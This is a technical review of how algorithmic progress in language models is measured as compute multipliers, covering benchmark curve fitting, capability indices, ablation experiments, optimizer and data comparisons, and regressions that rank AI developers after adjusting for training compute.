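The estimated compute ratio can depend on whether researchers plot accuracy or log-odds, because they usually train the old method at scattered budgets and fill in the rest with a simple curve. A straight line in accuracy isn't a straight line in log-odds, so the two plots can give different estimates between the measured points. If researchers had trained the old method at every budget, the choice wouldn't matter, because relabelling the vertical axis doesn't change the horizontal distance between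 two curves.

The table shows how much this matters by comparing three curves that, at a score of 50%, all rise by about 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. The third is the power law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to −log Q, where Q is accuracy.

| Assumed curve | Worth of 60% to 70% | Worth of 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in accuracy | 3.2× compute | 1.8× compute |
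| Straight line in log-odds | 3.6× compute | 8.8× compute |
| Power law in −log Q | 4.3× compute | 18× compute |

The choice of curve makes little difference in the middle of the score range, but near the top the compute ratios differ by a factor of ten. The straight line in accuracy is clearly wrong there because it would carry scores past 100%. Choosing between the other two curves requires data from models that score above 90%.

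Loss avoids the ceiling, but equal gaps in loss don't correspond to equal ratios of compute either. With an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible loss, going from 3.0 to 2.9 takes 2.0 times the compute, and going from 2.0 to 1.9 takes 2.8 times. Two models' losses are also comparable only if they are measured on the same text and the models use the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. This rules out many comparisons between released models.

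### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index puts many tests on one scale, so that it can still separate models after the easier tests have stopped doing so. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The statistical model behind it comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score(m, b) = σ(a_b × (K_m − D_b))

K_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and a_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is high, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

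For the original paper, Epoch AI used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. Two models that share no benchmark can still be comparable, because other models' scores link their benchmarks.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, since shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves every predicted score unchanged. Epoch AI set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The public index uses different units, in which GPT-5 scores about 150. Epoch also converts index values into expected scores on each benchmark.

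Converting index scores into a ratio of compute also requires a curve of capability against training compute. Epoch AI used such a curve to estimate that required compute falls sixfold each year.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no such scale has natural units. The formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% as half as much progress as a rise from 50% to 88% on every benchmark, though it stretches the curve by a different amount for each. Other S-shaped curves would fit about as well but space the models differently. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

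In Epoch's own figures, the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on another. The paper relates capability to time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and by the paper's formula each gain of that size multiplies the time horizon by 7.6.

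Lewis is right that the index can't show that one model is twice as capable as another. This objection is less serious for compute multipliers, because compute has a true zero and a natural unit. A multiplier of 4 means a quarter of the operations, whatever the units of the score. But an assumed curve can still distort the multiplier, as in the table above, and the result also depends on which skills go into the score. Epoch found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, but fell short on GeoBench, which involves images. Two models with the same index value and compute could therefore look equally efficient overall but differ greatly in efficiency on code.

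### Fitting and inverting a baseline curve

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe the conversion in unusual detail. They trained language models with removable parts, each specialised in one subject, such as virology. They wanted to know how much ability in a subject disappeared along with its part. A rise in loss can't be compared directly between subjects, so they converted each loss into a share of an ordinary model's training compute:

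1. They trained an ordinary model, the baseline, and measured its loss on each subject about 100 times at equal intervals during training.
2. For each subject, they fitted the curve L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Steps can stand in for compute because the baseline's size stays fixed.
3. They inverted the curve to get s = (A/L)^(1/α) − s₀, which turns any loss into a number of baseline steps.
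4. They put in the modified model's final loss, then divided the resulting number of steps by the number that matches the baseline's own final loss.

An invented baseline with A = 8, α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0 reaches a loss of 3.18 after 10,000 training steps. A modified model has a loss of 3.30, which is less than 4% higher. The baseline reaches that loss at about 7,000 steps, so the modified model's compute ratio is 0.70, equivalent to training the baseline with 30% less compute.

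In a test on children's stories, the modified model reached a ratio of 0.99 on stories about alien encounters when the part for that subject was active. On stories about deadlines, it reached 0.61 when the part for deadlines was switched off, meaning it predicted those stories about as well as the baseline did 61% of the way through training.

The last step also takes the baseline's number of steps from the fitted curve, instead of using the actual number, so that errors in the fit partly cancel. Roland and colleagues also left out the irreducible loss. If the formula included this floor, a modified model whose loss fell below it would have no equivalent number of steps. Leaving it out gives every positive loss an equivalent, but a ratio above 1 then describes a longer baseline run that nobody carried out. If the real curve flattens towards a floor, that ratio is too low.

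Another drawback of using a single run as the yardstick is that a model stopped 61% of the way through training usually isn't the best model that 61% of the compute could produce. Developers choose the model size and schedule the learning rate's decline to suit the planned length of a run. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained models of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results at each compute budget. That takes many more runs but comes closer to the definition of f(C).

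### Where the conversion breaks down

If the old method's performance levels off below the target, no amount of compute closes the gap and the multiplier is undefined. This often happens with the most important advances. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had, so the 44-fold figure leaves out whatever compute AlexNet saved over its predecessors. Hernandez and Brown guessed that scaling up DQN, an early program for playing video games, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute or more.

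One remedy is to compare systems at an easier target. When Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time, they compared all the versions at the lowest loss that every version could reach. A Transformer needs only about 10^15 FLOP to reach that loss, so the comparison provides little evidence about large models. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) instead looked for published cases where a smaller model with an improvement beat a larger model without it. If the larger model used five times the compute, the improvement is equivalent to at least a fivefold increase in compute, but how much more is unknown.

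Saturated tests make the conversion unreliable even when both models reach the target. At the slope of 0.79, one more right answer on a 200-question test corresponds to about 6% more compute at a score of 50%. At 98%, it corresponds to 2.3 times the compute, so a lucky guess could look like a major advance. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse by keeping the highest achievable score below 100%. Scores near the guessing level are just as hard to convert.

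If two methods' curves cross, no single multiplier describes them. In the earlier pair of invented methods, B starts with a reducible loss 10% higher than A's but gains more from extra compute. B's multiplier relative to A is 0.39 on today's budget and 3.9 on 100 times that budget.

When fitted curves are extrapolated far beyond the data, small errors in their exponents can greatly change the estimated compute ratio. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves to small LSTMs and Transformers, then extended them to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 100,000 times the compute of their experiments. They estimated that, with other improvements included, the total efficiency gain over LSTMs was 3,360-fold by 2023. The two fitted exponents, 0.067 and 0.093, differ by only 0.026. With performance at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, making that difference 25% smaller lowers the estimate to 485-fold, and making it 25% larger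 raises the estimate to 35,860-fold.

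## Experiments that train rival methods at equal compute

Two released models usually differ in design, data and training, so the compute multiplier between them doesn't show which difference mattered. To find out, researchers train two versions of a model that differ in only one component and compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss. An experiment that removes a component is called an ablation.

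Training rival methods at equal compute is the most direct way to measure a compute multiplier, but it is expensive. Nearly all published experiments therefore use models far smaller than commercial ones, and critics mainly question whether the results carry over to large models.

### Testing a change at several sizes

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer tests every proposed change to its pretraining method:

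1. The developer trains the existing method, the baseline, on a "ladder" of larger and larger models, with the same number of training tokens per active parameter on every rung.
2. It fits a scaling law to the baseline's losses.
3. It trains the changed version on every rung.
4. It inverts the baseline's scaling law to find the changed version's compute multiplier on each rung.

If the baseline's curve is L(C) = c + A × C^(−α), a changed version that reaches loss L with compute C has a multiplier of

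(A / (L − c))^(1/α) / C

The developer accepts a change if it reliably saves compute across the rungs without making training less stable or hurting benchmark results. Using several rungs guards against changes that help only small models. For example, if the multipliers on successive rungs were 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1, the change would probably do little for a much larger final model, even though it looked excellent on the smallest rung.

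Both versions also need equal tuning, for the reasons given in *Show Your Work*. A learning rate that suits the baseline may be far too high for its rival. Careful researchers therefore tune each version separately, which multiplies the number of training runs.

### Separate gains that don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 100,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

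| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (two rules for adjusting parameters) | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

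No single change doubled efficiency. Researchers often estimate total progress by multiplying the gains from individual changes, assuming that a twofold gain and a threefold gain make a sixfold one. When Gundlach and colleagues did this for all the changes, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, they got a 21.7-fold gain. They then compared the modern Transformer directly with an LSTM and measured only a 7.9-fold gain.

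The four changes made since the original Transformer of 2017 showed the same pattern. Their separate gains multiply to 3.55-fold, but reverting all four at once showed a combined gain of only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern model suit one another, as the parts of a modern car do. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping in just the old engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

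The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 and the 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Using individual training runs instead, Gundlach and colleagues got 2.7 for the post-2017 changes and 5.9 for the whole move from LSTMs. Both are still below the products of the separate gains, though 2.7 is not far below the 3.55 for the post-2017 changes.

### The Transformer's growing lead

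An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can relate each token directly to the earlier ones. To see whether the Transformer's advantage depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The switch to Transformers is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute multiplier changes with the amount of compute.

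The figure of 29 already appears to involve some extrapolation. By the published fit, an LSTM would need roughly 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the lower loss, but at the paper's 40 tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM would have used only about 10^17.

The post-2017 changes to the Transformer, by contrast, barely altered the scaling exponent, which was 0.089 with all four reverted and 0.093 for the modern version. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from these changes as constant, which is reasonable within the range they tested. But if the small difference in exponents is real, the gain would nearly double over a millionfold increase in compute.

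Gundlach and colleagues also broke down the 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs that they had extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 |

The first two gains are scale-dependent and account for 88% of the total. That share uses logarithms because the gains multiply: ln(352 × 3.7) is 88% of ln(3,360). At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, so a developer with a small compute budget would have seen much less progress over the same years than one at the frontier.

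This could explain much of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred from published models. It also explains how the same series of Transformers can seem to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with other Transformers. Growth in compute alone produces the 63% figure.

The extrapolation is the weak point. A newsletter post from Epoch AI called it heroic and warned against relying too much on one paper, since the scale dependence might change at larger scales. The post also noted that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap.

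Gundlach and colleagues' list of scale-dependent changes may also be too short, because researchers' budgets partly determine what they test. An earlier set of ablations in Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* left out a full mixture-of-experts design for this reason, and Gundlach and colleagues took their estimate for that design, a constant twofold gain, from other papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, which grew with compute. One found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, but if either is right, scale dependence explains even more of the progress than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

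### Dividing compute between size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Two years later DeepMind researchers tested that advice by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts. The Chinchilla rule is to increase model size and data at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

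Later studies found that the earlier advice was wrong because Kaplan and colleagues used small models, left some parameters out of their count, and used a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The error did little harm at the scale of the original experiments, but it wasted a lot of compute as budgets grew.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake from the formula DeepMind had fitted to its experiments:

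L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With 10^22 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.23. DeepMind's formula puts the best split of the same compute at about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. A model sized and trained by this formula needs only 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP to reach the same loss of 2.23, so the compute multiplier is 3.4. The multiplier is close to 1 at 10^19 FLOP and about 7 at 10^23.

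These multipliers apply only if developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022. For many models, nobody outside the company knows how the developer chose the model's size, so the historical gain could be smaller.

### New optimizers against a tuned baseline

An optimizer is the rule a training program uses to turn measured errors into changes to the parameters. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Papers introducing rival optimizers have commonly reported that these train models 1.4 to 2 times as efficiently as AdamW.

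Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that rival optimizers had been compared with badly tuned versions of AdamW. Many papers copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as efficiently. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double efficiency without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

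Optimizers need different settings to be compared fairly. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned eleven optimizers separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped. For larger models, they retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale, and for the largest, they predicted those values from the smaller runs.

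They then calculated how many more tokens AdamW would need to match each rival optimizer at the same model size. The best rivals, such as Muon and Soap, treat each table of parameters as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately.

| Model size (parameters) | Speed-up of the best optimizers over AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | up to 1.4× |
| 300–520 million | about 1.3× |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1× |

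At 1.2 billion parameters, the lower loss no longer brought better benchmark scores, with AdamW averaging 67.2% and Muon 67.0%. The comparison also leaves out the extra arithmetic these optimizers do at each step. Good implementations keep this overhead below 10%, but even a few per cent would offset a fair part of a 1.1-fold gain. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

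They also found that optimizers can change rank near the end of training, as the learning rate falls, so a researcher who stops both runs halfway may pick the worse one. The ranking also depends on the amount of data. Muon did best at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron, another optimizer of the same type, overtook it at eight times that ratio.

Later papers dispute how much the advantage shrinks with model size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes the reported decline to the rules researchers use to carry settings from small models to large ones. With the rules its researchers considered best, Muon and similar optimizers kept a fairly steady lead over AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters.

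*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the original team, again found that ordinary Muon saved only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant called MuonH, which holds the overall size (norm) of each weight matrix and of each update to it constant throughout training, achieved a speed-up of 20–30%, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, MuonH also finished with a lower loss than AdamW, though the team had picked the settings for both runs by hand.

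A poorly scaled learning rate can reverse a comparison's result. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a similar version of Muon was 1.58 times as efficient as ordinary Muon at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP with a correctly scaled learning rate. With a slightly mismatched learning rate, it was only 0.70 times as efficient.

Some papers still claimed larger gains in 2026. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that Muon needs 1.55 times less compute than AdamW to reach a fixed loss, with a confidence interval of 1.49 to 1.63. The interval comes from repeatedly refitting the curve to resampled results, so it doesn't account for the possibility that one optimizer had better settings. The effort of tuning can also matter in practice. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all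 20 paired comparisons at equal data, though not always at equal running time. With only one randomly chosen setting for each, Muon fell an average of 13.7% short of its best result, and AdamW fell 7.5% short.

Muon probably saves some compute, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it generally doubles compute efficiency. These experiments used far less compute than frontier training runs, so it is still unknown whether the saving shrinks in frontier models.

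As with optimizers, a later experiment lowered a large multiplier. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) concludes that an earlier 16-fold estimate overstated the extra compute needed to pretrain text diffusion models.

### Better data against better models

None of these experiments measures the effect of better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure it separately from the effect of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the network's design, optimizer and other settings) and a public collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections start with OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, and end with UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier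 to select useful pages from a much larger part of the web.

Patel and Han trained combinations of recipes and collections at several budgets up to 10^19 FLOP. They couldn't compare the models by loss, because loss depends on how closely the test text resembles the training text. A model trained on pages popular with Reddit users has an advantage in predicting similar pages, even if it is no more capable. Instead, they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which were mostly multiple-choice. Small models' scores on such tests are noisy, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starting points.

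At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 and newer model recipes gave 3.7. The two improvements worked mostly independently. A fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the full multipliers can be multiplied together, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than twofold a year.

Most of the 12-fold gain probably comes from the quality of the text, not its quantity. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, which is more than the 6 billion or so that a model trained with 10^19 FLOP needs at the Chinchilla ratio. The choice of tests may have favored the newer data, since its makers selected pages partly by their effect on model performance. Pages that improve scores on multiple-choice questions may help less with other tasks.

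The result doesn't mean that data mattered more at the frontier. Patel and Han think better designs mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, because they prevented instability and memory shortages. Experiments with small models can't detect that benefit. They also expect careful filtering to help large models less, because a large model has room to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it many times.

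Other work gives some support to this caution. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which the efficiency of most older web collections differed by no more than a factor of three, although the makers of one new collection claimed a tenfold gain. *Beam Model Technical Report* tries to avoid the problem by limiting the data for the smaller runs in its ladder in the same way as for the final run. Otherwise a small test could favour a strict filter that leaves too little text for the final model.

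### Measuring progress one year at a time

Scale dependence has become important in the debate about a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Many models of this process depend on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

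If r is high enough, progress accelerates. Otherwise, diminishing returns gradually bring it to a stop. One objection is that efficiency gains depend on scale. Developers measured past gains while compute was growing quickly, but compute would stay almost fixed in a software intelligence explosion, so the same discoveries would bring smaller gains.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but argues that its force depends on how companies calculate efficiency. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It could calculate the gain in two ways:

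- It could estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match the new model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3.
- It could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP, then estimate what the 2025 methods would need to match that. If the answer is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5.

The second calculation fits a world with fixed compute. Davidson guesses that companies use the first, which gives a somewhat inflated figure, but thinks the effect is small because they probably measure progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. Companies also compare new methods with their own recent ones, which already include older scale-dependent improvements such as the Transformer.

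All the specific numbers in Davidson's argument are invented for illustration, including the budgets and gains above and an example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. The small difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is therefore not evidence that the real bias is small.

The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured allow a rough check of Davidson's reasoning. They imply that tripling the Transformer's compute raises its multiplier over the LSTM by a factor of about 1.5, while a thousandfold increase raises it by a factor of about 15. So measuring after a single tripling would inflate the gain only modestly, even for a change as large as the switch to Transformers. This supports the reasoning, provided that companies do measure against recent methods and that the exponents hold at frontier scale.

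Davidson calls on companies to publish the figures needed for both calculations. Better data on efficiency would reduce much of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulates AI research with fixed compute and human labour. An explosion occurred in 49% of runs, and the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other input.

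## Ranking released models after adjusting for compute

Controlled experiments can isolate a single change, but they rarely involve models as large as the ones people use. Researchers can't control the sizes, methods or dates of released models, so they compare them using regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to a result while holding the others fixed. Adjusting for compute changes developers' rankings drastically, although some of the change comes from errors in the compute estimates.

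### Separating scale from efficiency

Mertens and colleagues fitted one equation to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of a model's score y on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. On the right side, β₀ is a constant, and the other terms are:

- **Scale.** C is training compute, and β is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute, about 0.79.
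- **Shared progress.** δ depends only on which of three release periods the model belongs to. It is zero for the first period, which ended in September 2023.
- **The developer.** ν is the same for all of a developer's models. It is zero for small developers, who serve as the reference group.
- **The model.** ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Developers release models of several sizes in the same period, and comparing those models shows how much compute helps. Comparing developers at the same compute and in the same period then gives ν. The formula M = 10^(term/0.79) converts any of the last three terms into a compute multiplier. Microsoft's ν is 1.41, so its models score as if they had about 60 times as much compute as a small developer's models.

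Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across the whole sample, and ε accounts for nearly half. The equation describes average results at each level of compute. The curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the best scores is more useful to someone planning a training run, but it doesn't rank developers.

### Developers in a new order

The table shows each major developer's multiplier relative to small developers. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals that treat β as exactly known. The last column comes from a separate regression on the top half of the major developers' models by compute (61 models).

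| Developer | Multiplier, all models | Range | Rank among larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 61 | 41–92 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37–99 | 4 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 | 7 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–390 | 3 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 2–22 | 8 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 | 6 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could be almost anywhere in the ranking. Microsoft's high rank is statistically much more certain, but it comes mainly from small models. Among larger models, its advantage over DeepSeek shrinks from about 26-fold to 1.3-fold. NVIDIA drops from first to last in the same comparison, and the coefficients imply that it is over 20,000 times less efficient than Meta, the next worst. No difference in methods could plausibly be that large, so that comparison probably includes very few NVIDIA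 models.

DeepSeek's last place looks like the result of a counting error. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the rule of thumb gives for 14.8 trillion training tokens and all 671 billion parameters. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters per token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, one-eighteenth as much. If the sample's other DeepSeek models were counted the same way, the developer's true multiplier is far above 2.3.

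### Compute at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. They traced the rise from Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, to GPT-4.5, the best in their last. They also compared Google's Flan-UL2, the first model from a major developer to score 15%, with NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, the smallest to do so.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
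|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The top score rose from 30% to 85%, and by this account extra compute alone would have raised it by more than that. Efficiency mattered much more for small models. For example, Minitron 4B matched Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute.

The −1.3 is the difference between GPT-4.5's term and Llama 2 70B's, so it doesn't measure GPT-4.5's efficiency alone. The published coefficients imply that Llama 2 70B did better than expected for a Meta model (+0.9) and that GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for an OpenAI model (−0.5). GPT-4.5 had the highest score, but a typical OpenAI model of the same period would have matched it with about a quarter of the compute.

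Even this conclusion depends on a doubtful figure for GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. For large proprietary models, the sample relies on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Its figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run as of July 2026. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, its own term would be about +0.2 instead of −0.5.

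The 80–90% figure may also be too high. When Mertens and colleagues left out the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the top model, with a score of 73%. Its log-odds are 1.8 higher than Llama 2 70B's. With DeepSeek-V3's compute corrected to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and β kept at 0.79, extra compute explains only about 0.5 of that difference, or roughly a quarter. This is only a rough check, because refitting the regression with corrected figures would also change β. But it suggests that miscounting the compute of mixture-of-experts models made compute look more important than it was.

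Models from the same developer also differ widely in compute efficiency, so knowing who made a model is a poor guide to how efficient it is. After adjusting for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. With equal compute, the two would score 65% and 35%. On MATH Level 5, the gap is 186-fold. Some of this variation reflects specialisation, since a model tuned for code may do poorly on general knowledge, and ε also includes errors in the compute estimates.

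### Could teachers explain the difference?

The regression counts the compute used to train the final model but not any teacher model, which makes student models look more efficient than they were. Microsoft's small Phi models are a likely case, since they learned partly from synthetic text. Epoch AI describes Phi as a good example of how such data can raise measured efficiency.

Writing a token takes a third as many operations per parameter as training on it. For the missing compute to explain a 60-fold advantage, a teacher that wrote every training token would therefore need about 180 times as many active parameters as the student. For a student with 14 billion parameters, that means 2.5 trillion, which is implausible. The teacher would use more compute if most of its text were discarded, but writing the data probably explains only a small part of Microsoft's multiplier.

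Counting the teacher's own training compute, however, could erase the student's advantage. GPT-4 took at least 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Denain's data. If GPT-4 were the teacher, adding all of that compute to the student's total would cancel a 60-fold advantage for any student that took less than about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

Minitron 4B is a clearer case. NVIDIA made it by cutting down its Nemotron-4 15B model, then training the smaller network on 94 billion tokens with the original as teacher. The regression counts only the smaller network's training, about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, 300 times as much. Including that raises Minitron's compute from a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's to nearly six times as much. It makes sense to include it here because the original's parameters went directly into Minitron, and the European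 Commission's rules would count it for the same reason.

So uncounted compute can explain all the saving in the best-known small-model example, and possibly much of Microsoft's advantage. We can't tell whether it explains the differences between developers in general, because few disclose which models they used to generate training data.

### Training towards the test

Developers can also raise scores by training a model on the kind of task a benchmark contains. This is legitimate, unlike contamination, where the test questions themselves end up in the training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured how much such training distorts comparisons at equal compute.

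Researchers tested 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, that had no training beyond pretraining. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same pretraining compute by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, leaving no significant difference between the two groups.

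Two further experiments point to practice as the cause. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave only some of the older models this practice, those models outperformed the other older models by about as much as the newer ones had. The researchers also changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no advantage in the usual format, where the evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation, but they had a large advantage when the same questions appeared as lettered choices. Models that had memorised the questions should have done well in both formats, so contamination probably matters less than skill at multiple choice.

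Giving the models equal practice changed their GSM8K rankings by an average of 7.7 places, and one model moved 21 places. Qwen 1.5 had looked far more efficient than Llama 2 and an older family called Pythia, but with equal practice all three followed nearly the same curve. The best scores at each level of compute had also seemed to improve since November 2023, but with equal practice that improvement was a sixth as large.

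The adjustment may go too far. If a developer's pretraining data taught a model to solve maths problems, its customers benefit, and giving every model extensive maths practice hides that benefit. The study's models also date from before mid-2024. Still, its results give good reason to distrust large efficiency multipliers that come from a single multiple-choice test, including Microsoft's 60.5 on MMLU-Pro.

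### Threefold or sixtyfold a year

The same regressions can estimate algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed result. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a fall of a little under threefold a year. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress was 7.5-fold between their first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year, but all of it came between the first period and the second.

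The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures capability by score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several capability levels, it selects the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to their compute over time. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

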